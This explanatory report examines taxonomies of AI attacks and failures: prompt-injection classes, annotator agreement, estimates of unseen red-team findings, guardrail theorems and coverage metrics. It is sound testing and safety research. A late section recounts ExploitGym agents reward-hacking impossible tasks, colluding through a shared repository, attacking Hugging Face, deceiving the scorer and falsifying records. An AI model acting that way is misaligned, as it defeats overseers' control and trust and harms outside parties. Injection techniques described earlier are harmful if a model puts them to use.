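| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
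| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one attack can use several classes. Beneath the classes are 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and removed exact duplicates, almost half of the 868,374 records, leaving 444,498 attack instructions. About 94% of these come from three sets of competition and game submissions, and some of those submissions are not attacks. Only 8,663 records have PIAtlas labels: 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

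A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled each record by listing every technique present and quoting the words that showed it. The codebook gives a fixed order of tests. Obfuscation comes first because the annotator has to decode any hidden text before judging the rest. The codebook also has rules for recurring borderline cases. For example, a claim of authority counts as social engineering in ordinary prose but as structural spoofing when made through an imitation system tag.

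The first author then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes, with a kappa of 0.95. They matched exactly on classes for 87% of records, but on techniques for only 56%. The 56% figure overstates the disagreement, because a record typically has about three techniques and a single difference counts as a mismatch. A score that gives credit for partial matches was 0.92 out of 1.

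These results support claims about the six classes much better than claims about the 34 techniques. They do not show whether different people would classify the same failure the same way, because no second person labelled the sample. The kappa of 0.95 shows that the model's labels closely match those of the codebook's author. A tester at another company, who did not help write the codebook, might read it differently.

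### Placing 44 earlier schemes on one axis

Damianakis and Psounis also reviewed 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets, including those of NIST, MITRE and OWASP, and tried to place all 1,488 of their categories in the six classes. They assigned 779 to at least one class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route, so no category needed a seventh class.

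A tester who has results under two older schemes can use the exercise to look up which categories in the two schemes mean roughly the same thing. The exercise is less useful as evidence that six classes are enough, because the authors placed the categories themselves and could put an awkward one outside the taxonomy instead of counting it against the six. To show how much the placement depends on judgement, someone else would have to repeat it without seeing the authors' results.

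### What benchmarks and competing attackers used

The last two columns of the table differ most on obfuscation, which appears in 5% of benchmark templates and 69% of competition templates. Labelling errors cannot explain the gap, since correcting the shares with the 300 hand-labelled records changes them to 4.6% and 63.2%. The gap also holds for each benchmark separately, as none uses obfuscation in more than 30% of its templates.

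The gaps for structural spoofing and social engineering do not appear in every benchmark. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and contains no social engineering, which lowers the average. In AgentDojo, 94% of the templates use structural spoofing and 89% use social engineering, both higher shares than in the competition.

AgentDojo and three other benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences for agents each cover between two and four of the six classes, and none has a scenario-framing template. A good score on one of them is therefore evidence about only some ways of building an injection. The authors recommend that benchmarks cover every class and include attacks by people who can see and adapt to a defence. The case for covering obfuscation is strong, but the case for scenario framing is weaker because the competitors rarely used it either.

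The competition figures describe what people tried, which may differ from what works. Only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their goal, and the labelled sample over-represents submissions that at least got the assistant to use its email tool. The figures also come from a single competition whose only target was an email assistant.

### Whether the categories are real

High agreement does not make a category meaningful. For example, two people can sort others by star sign with perfect agreement (a kappa of 1). Damianakis and Psounis therefore looked for the techniques in the text without using the labels.

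They took the 4,663 benchmark templates, replaced each attacker's request with a placeholder, and used a program called an encoder to turn each template into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They instructed the encoder to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic. They then used a second program to sort the templates into 33 clusters and compared the clusters with the technique labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.51. Without the instruction, the score was 0.36, and grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40.

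The techniques therefore affect the wording in ways that a template's origin doesn't explain, but these effects depend on each benchmark's style. Within one benchmark, two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 48% of the time, against 9% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 0.2% of the time, less often than random pairs (4.8%), so the clusters reflect more than how the attacks were built.

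The result also does not show that there are six classes. The comparison used 631 combinations of classes and techniques, and the authors did not test whether a rival taxonomy would match the clusters as well. The clusters are poorly separated, scoring 0.12 on a measure whose maximum is 1. Another clustering method, which does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, produced only two. These results poorly support the authors' conjecture that attacks form dense regions with gaps between them, although the authors point out that encoders also respond to topic and grammar, which could blur real boundaries.

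It would be more useful for testers to know whether a system can resist one class of attack and still be vulnerable to another. They cannot learn this from clusters of text, because the encoder that produced the clusters is not the model under attack. They would need to run attacks from each class against defended systems and compare the results.

### MAST and its fourteen failure modes

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, classifies failures instead of attacks. Cemri and colleagues, who published it in 2025, derived its categories from *traces*, the logs of what each agent wrote and did. They collected traces from seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Six expert annotators took part in the analysis, and the group revised the categories over repeated rounds of labelling traces independently and comparing the results.

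The result was 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group covers failures in how people specified or designed the system, such as disobeying the task specification or losing the conversation history. The second is misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. The third is poor verification, such as accepting an answer nobody checked. An attacker could cause many of these failures, but all of them can also happen without one.

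The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model annotator, which agreed with the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). Both figures are high, but the annotators reached 0.88 after a process designed to produce agreement. People who have spent several rounds discussing what "ignored another agent's input" means will apply that label more consistently than a newcomer who has only the written definition.

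Later work by other groups gives a rough idea of how consistent classifications with MAST are. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) merged MAST's most common patterns into four categories. Three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds practised on examples, then chose a primary category for each failure. Their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters. *Ask Your Advisor* applied the original 14 modes to new traces and reports that the primary labels matched exactly in 87.5% of cases, without a correction for chance.

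Neither study repeated the original test on the original traces, so the drop from 0.88 to 0.62 may partly reflect harder cases or having to choose a single primary category. The drop still suggests that a standards committee should expect agreement closer to 0.6 than 0.9 from trained outsiders.

MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of the modes, including conversation reset, do not arise when each agent keeps a private context. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified three forecasting failures and found that one, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, did not match any single mode.

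### Cases with several labels

Asking for one primary label per failure can determine the result. Beesetty (2026) found this with his own taxonomy in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. He gave maths problems in eleven languages to twelve models and classified 1,546 failures. In a "collapse", the model identifies a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. In a "drift", the early steps are right and a later error spreads through the rest.

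Half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one category. The classifier tested the categories in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and kept the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty put drift first, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across all possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26% to 76% for the same model answers.

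A standard could fix the order so that everyone gets the same answer, but the resulting ranking would still be the committee's invention. It is better to record every label that applies and the share of cases that carry each one. Beesetty withdrew his original ranking and did this instead.

However, recording several labels makes coverage easier to inflate. Some templates in PIAtlas combine five classes, so a developer could run one such attack and claim to have covered five of the taxonomy's six classes. If the attack failed, the developer would not know which part the model had resisted. A tester can avoid this problem by requiring several attacks for each class, in different combinations. Testing each class alone would give clearer results but is often unrealistic. For example, of the 252 benchmark templates that use obfuscation, only four use it alone.

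### Vague boundaries

People who classify failures usually disagree mainly about particular pairs of categories. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorts wrong medical answers into three failure modes. Two experts classifying such answers reached a kappa of 0.61, and most of their disagreements concerned one pair of modes. A language model that checked the automatic labels for those two modes agreed with 88% of the labels for one and 44% for the other. An average over both would have hidden this difference, so agreement figures are more useful when researchers publish them for each category.

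Clearer instructions improve agreement. In *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looked for critical failures in written how-to procedures. Their agreement started at 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, and rose to 0.59 after the researchers refined the protocol and chose the three annotators who understood it best. When the annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, agreement was only 0.31. Part of the improvement came from choosing the annotators, and auditors who use a published standard will not have been selected this way.

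*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that experts found it easier to judge failures with concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts a report, than failures that required them to interpret the agent's thinking. The researchers treat their results on the second kind as less certain. This is another reason to record action types, since two testers are more likely to agree that an agent sent a file than that someone hijacked its goal. Causes are even harder to agree on, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts disagreed substantially about which step had caused a failure.

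Classifying failures on separate axes makes each question simpler, but disagreements accumulate across the axes. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), two people classified failures by source, stage, capability and type, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.79. If two testers agree 85% of the time on each of four axes and their disagreements are unrelated, they will put a case in the same cell, meaning the same category on all four axes, only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). A standard that counts cells therefore needs higher agreement on each axis than one that reports the axes separately.

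### Language models as classifiers

Few organisations can pay people to read thousands of traces, so they use language models instead and often report good results. In *AlphaDiana*, the model's average kappa with the two human annotators was 0.54, slightly higher than the humans' kappa with each other. But the model agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, so how well it scored would have depended on which annotator was used as the reference.

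High agreement can also hide a loss of detail. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) replaced a model annotator that had used only three of the five available labels in fifty judgements, while one human annotator had used four and the other all five. On a simpler yes-or-no version of the question, the model had agreed with one human more closely (0.76) than a second human did (0.68), so that version alone would have favoured the model.

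Agreement between several models is not much more reliable. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used three models to label 150 failures, and at least two of the three agreed on 88% of them. But no model chose either of two failure modes, out of seven, that together accounted for 45 of the failures under the researchers' own rules. The models had not received the information that defined those two modes, so their agreement could not reveal that they had missed them. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models can still disagree about the cause of a failure when they receive the same definitions and inputs.

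Beesetty compared classifications by Claude Sonnet 5, the model his study used as its classifier, with those of native speakers of all eleven languages. The model and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (0.93) but hardly at all on whether a failure was a collapse (0.09). When a second group of native speakers classified the same failures, the two human groups reached a kappa of 0.66, excluding cases the second group called unclear. This suggests that the low agreement on collapse came from the model rather than from a vague category.

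The disagreement came mostly from the model's instructions. The humans had received a narrower definition, an example and a single yes-or-no question, while the model had to search every transcript for evidence of every failure. When the same model received the humans' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group of humans rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same cases. Without that second group, Beesetty would have attributed the disagreement to the category itself. The study covers only one category of mathematical error, and the humans and the model may have agreed partly because they had all seen the same example.

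PIAtlas did not use independent annotators. Its author wrote the codebook, a model applied it, and the author then judged the model's classifications, so an error in the codebook could go unnoticed throughout. Independent annotators would be more likely to notice it, especially if they could mark a case as unclear or say that no category fits.

Human reviewers may also notice errors in the test itself. Two of Beesetty's problems asked what share of the puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted that some of them did. The expected answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. Across 32 answers to these versions, the model recorded 27 collapses, while the two groups of humans recorded four and eight. One reviewer explained, without being asked, that the text never mentioned the spots.

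## Whether a taxonomy leaves failures out

Two people can agree perfectly on how to apply a taxonomy and still both miss a failure that its writers never thought of. Whether a taxonomy is complete depends partly on whether every recorded failure fits a category, which anyone with a set of incident reports can check. It also depends on how many kinds of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers can only estimate that number, and their estimates rest on assumptions that red teaming tends to violate.

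### Checking the categories against incident records

To find gaps in a taxonomy, researchers try to sort real incidents into its categories and count those that fit none. For *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of more than 1,200 events. They report assigning every incident by hand to one of 29 groups, such as prompt injection, leaks of personal information and discriminatory outcomes. The groups contain more than 120 specific vulnerabilities.

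The taxonomy may not fit the incidents as well as it seems to. The incident counts for its 29 groups add up to 624, about half the total, and they don't show what happened to the rest. The taxonomy also has no group for incidents that fit nowhere, so whoever sorted them had to put an awkward case in the nearest group or leave it out. The researchers derived the groups from these same incidents, which makes a good fit almost inevitable.

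A fairer check would freeze the categories on a set date and apply them to later incidents, with "none of these" as a permitted answer. It would also need many incidents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model does harm in 1% of trials, a tester needs 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. By the same arithmetic, if 299 later incidents all fit the categories, the missing kinds probably make up less than 1% of recorded incidents. Ruling out kinds that make up one incident in 100,000 would take about 300,000 incidents, and the database has little more than 1,200.

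Even a taxonomy that fits every recorded failure may leave out failures that were never recorded. An incident enters a public database if somebody notices it, realises that AI was involved and tells the public. A chatbot insulting a customer easily meets all three conditions, because the customer can share a screenshot. An assistant leaving a deadline out of a summary may meet none of them. Companies also see failures in their own tests that outsiders do not. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing, and that the public learned of this through a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026. If the same failures had not reached anyone else's computers, there might have been no disclosures.

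This bias affects the scores in CORTEX. Muhammad and colleagues rate each group's likelihood from 0 to 5 by how often it appears in the database compared with the other groups. "UI-induced overtrust", in which an interface makes people trust a system too much, has two incidents and a likelihood of 0. Toxic or misleading output has 66 incidents and a likelihood of 5. But people who trust a system too much are badly placed to report it, so a count of two is weak evidence of how often it happens. Muhammad and colleagues say that two further sources reduce the bias, but they use those sources to judge severity, and the likelihoods still come from the one database.

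The choice of database matters too. Prompt injection ranks third among the 29 groups, with 42 incidents, but it would have fallen outside the top ten in the incident records that OWASP used for its 2026 list. Incident records are therefore good for finding a missing category, since one incident that fits no existing category is enough, but they are poor evidence that a taxonomy is complete.

### Estimating the kinds that nobody has seen

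According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War when they developed a method for estimating what nobody has seen. The method treats things seen only once as evidence about things not seen at all.

Suppose a red team has 200 findings, which it has sorted into 40 categories. Twelve categories contain a single finding and six contain two. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next finding belongs to a new category is the number of categories seen once, divided by the number of findings:

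12 / 200 = 6%

This works because the estimate treats each finding in turn as if it had come last. For 12 of the 200 findings, the category appears only once, so each of those would have been a new kind. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and the usual margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

The 6% is a probability, so it doesn't show how many categories are missing. It could come from one fairly common category or from hundreds of very rare ones. It also doesn't reflect severity. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts barely affects the estimate, even if it empties a bank account.

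To estimate the number of categories, ecologists use a formula called *Chao1*, which they developed for counting species. It adds to the observed categories the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 40 + 12 = 52

So the red team has probably missed at least 12 kinds. The formula is accurate only if the rare kinds are all about equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find than the rest, the true number is higher. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) treats Chao1 as a lower bound for this reason. In its example of microbes in apple orchard soil, Chao1 gave 1,241 species and three other methods gave between 1,477 and 1,552.

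Both calculations depend heavily on the categories seen once, where labelling errors also distort the results most. Suppose six of the 12 findings that are alone in their categories are mislabelled and belong in large existing categories. That leaves 34 categories, six of them seen once. The estimated chance of a new kind of failure falls from 6% to 3%, and the Chao1 figure falls from 52 to 37. Six mistakes in 200 findings is an optimistic assumption if trained outsiders agree only moderately on which category a failure belongs to.

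The level of detail in the categories matters even more. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) describes repeated attacks by language models on the same vulnerable system. One model, GPT-4o-mini, took 98 different paths in 100 runs. If each path counts as a kind, at least 96 kinds occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that the next run has at least a 96% chance of producing a new one. If the only kinds are "full break-in" (56 runs) and "anything less" (44 runs), the estimated chance is zero. Both estimates are valid, but an estimate of unseen kinds is meaningful only after someone decides how finely to divide them.

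### Why red teaming breaks the assumptions

Both estimates assume that the findings are independent draws from a stable source. Red-team findings don't fit this assumption, because red teamers learn from what they and their colleagues have already found.

Suppose a teammate is impressed by six of the 12 tricks seen once and successfully repeats each of them once. The team now has 206 findings, with six categories seen once and 12 seen twice. The chance of a new kind appears to fall from 6% to 2.9%, and the Chao1 figure falls from 52 to 41.5, though the system is the same and nobody has looked anywhere new. A team that earns a bonus only for new kinds of failure would distort the figures in the opposite direction. Its members would drop each trick after one success, so almost every category would contain a single finding, and the estimated chance of a new kind would stay near 100% even if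 they had found nearly every kind.

The source also changes as developers repair models, attackers acquire new tools, and products gain new abilities. Some of the seven categories that Microsoft added in June 2026 concern software that almost no one used when the company's red team wrote the first version of the taxonomy, so no estimate based on the earlier findings could have included them.

The estimates also cover only what a particular team can find. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating a red-team exercise does not necessarily widen its coverage if the organisers recruit the team in the same way. A team of English-speaking security engineers who test only text will eventually stop finding new kinds of failure, and the Good–Turing estimate will approach zero. The low estimate would be a fair sign that these engineers have run out of ideas, but it would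 not account for attacks in Bengali or in audio.

Software testers have had some success with the same methods under similar difficulties. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. He treated each input as an animal and each behaviour of the program as a species. His experiments ran for a total of 8.2 months on six programs. The fuzzer he used adapts to earlier results, so its inputs were not independent, but the estimates were still reasonably accurate and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

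Red teams will probably do less well, because a fuzzer can produce millions of inputs and a tool can assign each to a species automatically, whereas a red team may have a few hundred findings labelled by hand. One finding can also show several failures. Böhme describes a separate model for inputs that belong to more than one species, but he did not test it in his experiments.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) discusses how to correct for adaptive searching. Ecologists who search more thoroughly near earlier finds use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to finds that their method made more likely. The estimator requires knowing how likely each find was, and nobody knows how likely a human attacker was to think of a particular trick. A second suggestion, comparing predictions with results during testing, would be easier to adopt. At the estimated rate of 6%, the red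 team should expect about three new kinds of failure in its next 50 findings. If it finds ten, the team will know early that the estimate is wrong.

No published study appears to have applied either estimator to the findings of an AI red team. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses Good–Turing, but to analyse how models make up facts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. Its system reports six measures, including how fast it discovers vulnerabilities, how many of six threat categories it has reached and how far each finding is from known attacks, but none estimates how many kinds remain undiscovered. Kaur also assumes roughly independent trials and regards the effect of adaptive testing on rare harms as the most important open question for her results.

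The raw counts (how many categories a team found once, twice and so on) would still be worth publishing, because reporting them takes no extra work and others could use them to try better methods later. A standard should not accept a low estimate as evidence that a list is complete.

### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, who also led the agency's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning. He says it shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt can defeat it. This sounds as if it might also mean that no finite list of failures can be complete, in which case there would be little point in refining the estimates above.

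Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's argument has five steps.

1. An AI system receives prompts, which are strings of text. In the ideal case they can be of any length, and the system has unlimited computing power.
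2. The organisation that runs the system has a policy, which divides prompts into those it blocks and those it allows. A guardrail is anything that enforces the policy, including cleaned training data, filters, approval steps and monitoring. All of these are forms of computation, so one theorem can cover them all.
3. The set of blocked prompts is infinite. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
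4. A guardrail works as a checker, which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
5. For any such checker, there is a true statement related to the blocked prompts for which it will never accept a proof.

The statement in the fifth step is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". For any *n*, only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement must be true of most of them.

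A program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a prompt for which the checker accepts the statement, and then print that prompt. Only the number *n* in this program has to change as *n* grows, and writing down even a million takes just 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore much shorter than *n* bits. If its search succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would print a prompt that, according to an accepted proof, no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt.

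The theorem is about the lengths of programs, and it does not prove Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The prompts in the proof all come from the set that the policy blocks, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that would print it. The search program in the proof even depends on some way of identifying the blocked prompts, because it has to go through them one by one.

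The gap is easy to see if a company blocks every prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite and every step of the proof applies, so the checker still cannot prove the statement about program lengths. Yet no prompt can get past this guardrail. Such a system is useless, and a realistic guardrail has to let good prompts through while it stops bad ones, which is the difficult part. The proof makes no use of the difference between good and bad prompts.

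Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one, but he says there are not enough resources on Earth to go through them all. The obstacle for real systems is therefore a lack of resources, and a theorem about unprovable statements adds little to it.

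NIST's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails and prepare to recover when they fail. This advice would be sensible even without Vassilev's theorem, because experience is better evidence for it. In the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers succeeded at least occasionally against even the most resistant of 13 models. Vassilev also lists several reasons why language is hard to police, including that the same request could just as well come from a historian as from a criminal.

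### From guardrails to taxonomies

Even if the stronger claim is true and every finite set of guardrails lets some harmful prompt through, it doesn't follow that every finite taxonomy leaves out some failure.

A short list of failures can cover an unlimited number of attacks, because a taxonomy only needs a category for a failure once someone has found it, whereas a guardrail has to identify a harmful prompt before the model acts on it. The categories "odd" and "even" cover every whole number, although nobody could list all the numbers. Similarly, the category "sends a file to a recipient the user did not choose" covers every failure of that kind, including those caused by emails that nobody has written yet.

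This kind of completeness is easy to achieve, however. "The system did something it should not have done" covers every failure by definition, and so does any list that ends with "other", but neither helps a tester decide what to try. A standards committee needs categories narrow enough to do that, and the reply about broad categories does not show that a list of narrow categories can be complete.

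Taken literally, the rule to split a category wherever its parts could get different test results would require endless splitting, since a model may refuse a request and then comply when the user changes one word. Whoever writes the taxonomy has to stop at some point, and will probably leave some important difference inside a category, where no tester looks for it. This is a judgement about how models behave, which Vassilev's theorem neither proves nor contradicts.

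### The theorem about finite rulebooks

A theorem from November 2026 helps distinguish describing a failure from checking for it. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides which may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules, can read the code and can take as long as he likes. He has one rulebook for programs he may allow and another for programs he must refuse. Every decision must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

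One rule is that a program must never open the safe. Some programs try to solve a puzzle and open the safe if they succeed. Such a program obeys the rule only if its puzzle has no solution, and no general method can establish that for every puzzle. One of Pérez-Acle's programs looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unresolved when he wrote. The program never opened the safe in tests of up to a million steps.

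If a rule forbids a program from opening a safe, seeing the safe open proves a violation, but no amount of watching proves that the program will never open it. For two other rules, watching can't fully prove either a violation or compliance. One requires the published output to be the same whichever of two secrets the program holds. The other requires the program to answer every request eventually, and a program that has not answered yet may just be slow.

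| | Vassilev | Pérez-Acle |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardrail or gatekeeper judges | Prompts | Programs |
| What it cannot always prove | That no short program prints a given prompt | That a given program obeys the rule |
| What this means for safety | No direct consequence | No finite rulebook can clear every safe program and no unsafe one |
| What this means for a taxonomy | No direct consequence | A category can have an exact definition and still lack a complete test |

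Pérez-Acle's unprovable statements are about safety itself, so his theorem bears much more directly on guardrails. It also partly supports the reply about broad categories. He stresses that each of his rules has a short, exact description. "Opens the safe" and "never opens the safe" cover every possible program, so they form a complete taxonomy. But no procedure can always confirm which programs belong in the second category.

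Any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program also fails to clear some safe program of about the rulebook's own length, so making the rulebook longer does not remove the problem. Setting a time limit removes it, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit, but any method that is always right must take nearly that long for some programs. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone builds one deliberately, but this gives little reassurance to testers whose job is to anticipate people who do.

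Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still use a checkable list that contains everything he must allow and nothing he must refuse, and treat the cases in between as he likes. The developer of the office assistant could similarly let the assistant send files only to addresses that an employee has approved. She would not need to foresee every email that someone might write to make it send files elsewhere.

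### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A failure can fit several published categories without any of them leading a tester to it, as an event from the summer of 2026 shows. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

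In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository. The agents turned the repository into a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

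The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work to see how they got the strings. METR understands that OpenAI had not included such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked. The agents organised large projects to deceive the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify their records. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale.

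METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. The numbers may change, but the central facts, that the agents under investigation communicated and attacked an outside company together, are well supported.

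Several categories from before July 2026 come close to parts of this.

| Earlier category | Test that it suggests | What the test might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (Siva Kumar and colleagues; Muhammad and colleagues) | Give an agent a task that it can pass only by cheating | Attempts to deceive the scorer |
| Poor isolation (Microsoft) | Check whether one agent can see or affect another's workspace | The shared repository |
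| Insecure communication between agents (OWASP) | Forge messages between agents that are supposed to communicate | Probably nothing, since these agents had no approved way to communicate |
| Misalignment between agents (Cemri and colleagues) | Check whether agents ignore or withhold information | Nothing, since the agents cooperated well |
| Rogue agents (OWASP) | No particular test | Anything or nothing |

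A tester who covered both of the first two rows would have had the best chance of finding this failure, because reward hacking was the motive and poor isolation was the means. But someone who tested for reward hacking with one agent at a time would have seen it try to cheat alone, because it had no other agent to write to. Someone who tested isolation in the usual way would have checked whether an attacker could cross from one workspace to another, and would have had less reason to check whether hundreds of agents would use the gap to organise themselves.

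Taxonomies of attacks helped less because they start from an adversary, and there was none here. NIST's draft of November 2026, four months after the event, still organises its general hierarchy around an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The agents fit that hierarchy only if the tester treats them as the attackers. The category that best suits the break-in, "control incident", comes from guidance that US agencies published in October. Researchers had written about collusion between AI agents well before 2026, so a tester who read beyond the security lists could have come closer to anticipating the event. Even so, one of METR's investigators, who knew the field well, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

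The event is easy to classify with hindsight. Someone checking the older lists against incident records would file it under reward hacking or rogue agents and count it as a success for the taxonomy. A harder and more useful check would be to give testers a list that predates an incident they have not heard of, and see whether they write a test that could have revealed the failure.

The July case also suggests that a list can lack an axis even when it seems to have the right categories. Input modality, channel and action type all describe what happens to a single agent, not how many agents are running at once or what they share. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether different instances of a model colluded. Testers can check for collusion before release by running many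 agents together on tasks that some of them cannot complete honestly and monitoring everything the agents can write to.

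## How adversarial test coverage is measured

Adversarial test coverage is the fraction of a list of possible tests that a tester has tried. If the list has no entry for agents working together, a product can reach 100% coverage even though nobody has tested its agents together. Two testers with the same list and the same test records can still report very different figures, because they may count different things and require different numbers of attempts before they consider an item covered.

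### Cells, weights and pairs

Suppose an assistant accepts text, images, audio and video, and can read, write, send, run code and pay. With six attack techniques, the tester has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 cells. The simplest measure is the share of them she has tested:

cell coverage = applicable cells tested / all applicable cells

If she tries all six techniques against all five types of action, but only as text, she has tested 30 cells and her coverage is 25%. The figure depends on which cells are applicable. If the developer says that the assistant discards audio and video, the number of applicable cells falls to 60 and the same 30 tests give 50%, but this is correct only if the assistant does discard them.

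Cell coverage gives a misread file the same importance as a fraudulent payment. A weighted measure corrects this:

weighted coverage = total weight of tested cells / total weight of all applicable cells

Suppose the weights are 1 for reading, 2 for writing, 4 for sending, 5 for running code and 8 for paying. A tester who tries every read and write cell has covered 48 of the 120 cells (40%) but only 15% of the total weight. These weights are judgements about risk, and a developer who chose them after the tests could give low weights to the cells she had skipped. A tester can instead weight each cell by the number of known attacks in it, which takes less judgement but gives more weight to the cells researchers have studied most.

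Testing every cell soon becomes expensive, so software testers often settle for combinations of two values, such as "image, payment" or "payment, role-play":

pairwise coverage = pairs of values tested / all possible pairs of values

The example has 74 pairs, of which 20 combine a modality and an action, 24 a modality and a technique, and 30 an action and a technique. Each test covers one pair of each kind, so the tester needs at least 30 tests to cover the 30 pairs of action and technique. Thirty tests are enough if she rotates the modalities so that each one is tested with every action and every technique.

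| Test set | Tests | Single values tried | Pairs tried | Cells tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value at least once | 6 | 100% | 24% at most | 5% |
| A base case, then one change at a time | 13 | 100% | 36% | 11% |
| Every action and technique, as text only | 30 | 80% | 55% | 25% |
| Every pair | 30 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Every cell | 120 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that only six tests are enough to make the claim "we tested every modality, every action and every technique" true. The two sets of 30 tests have the same cell coverage, but the text-only set misses almost half of the pairs.

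"Pairwise coverage" has more than one meaning. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues call the formula above total coverage. Their "simple" coverage counts a pair of axes only if the tests include every combination of their values. The text-only set completes one of the three pairs of axes, so its simple coverage is 33%, while its total coverage is 55%. In the paper's example of four tests of four yes-or-no settings, simple coverage is 33% and total coverage is 79%. A standard that required "80% pairwise coverage" would have to specify which measure to use.

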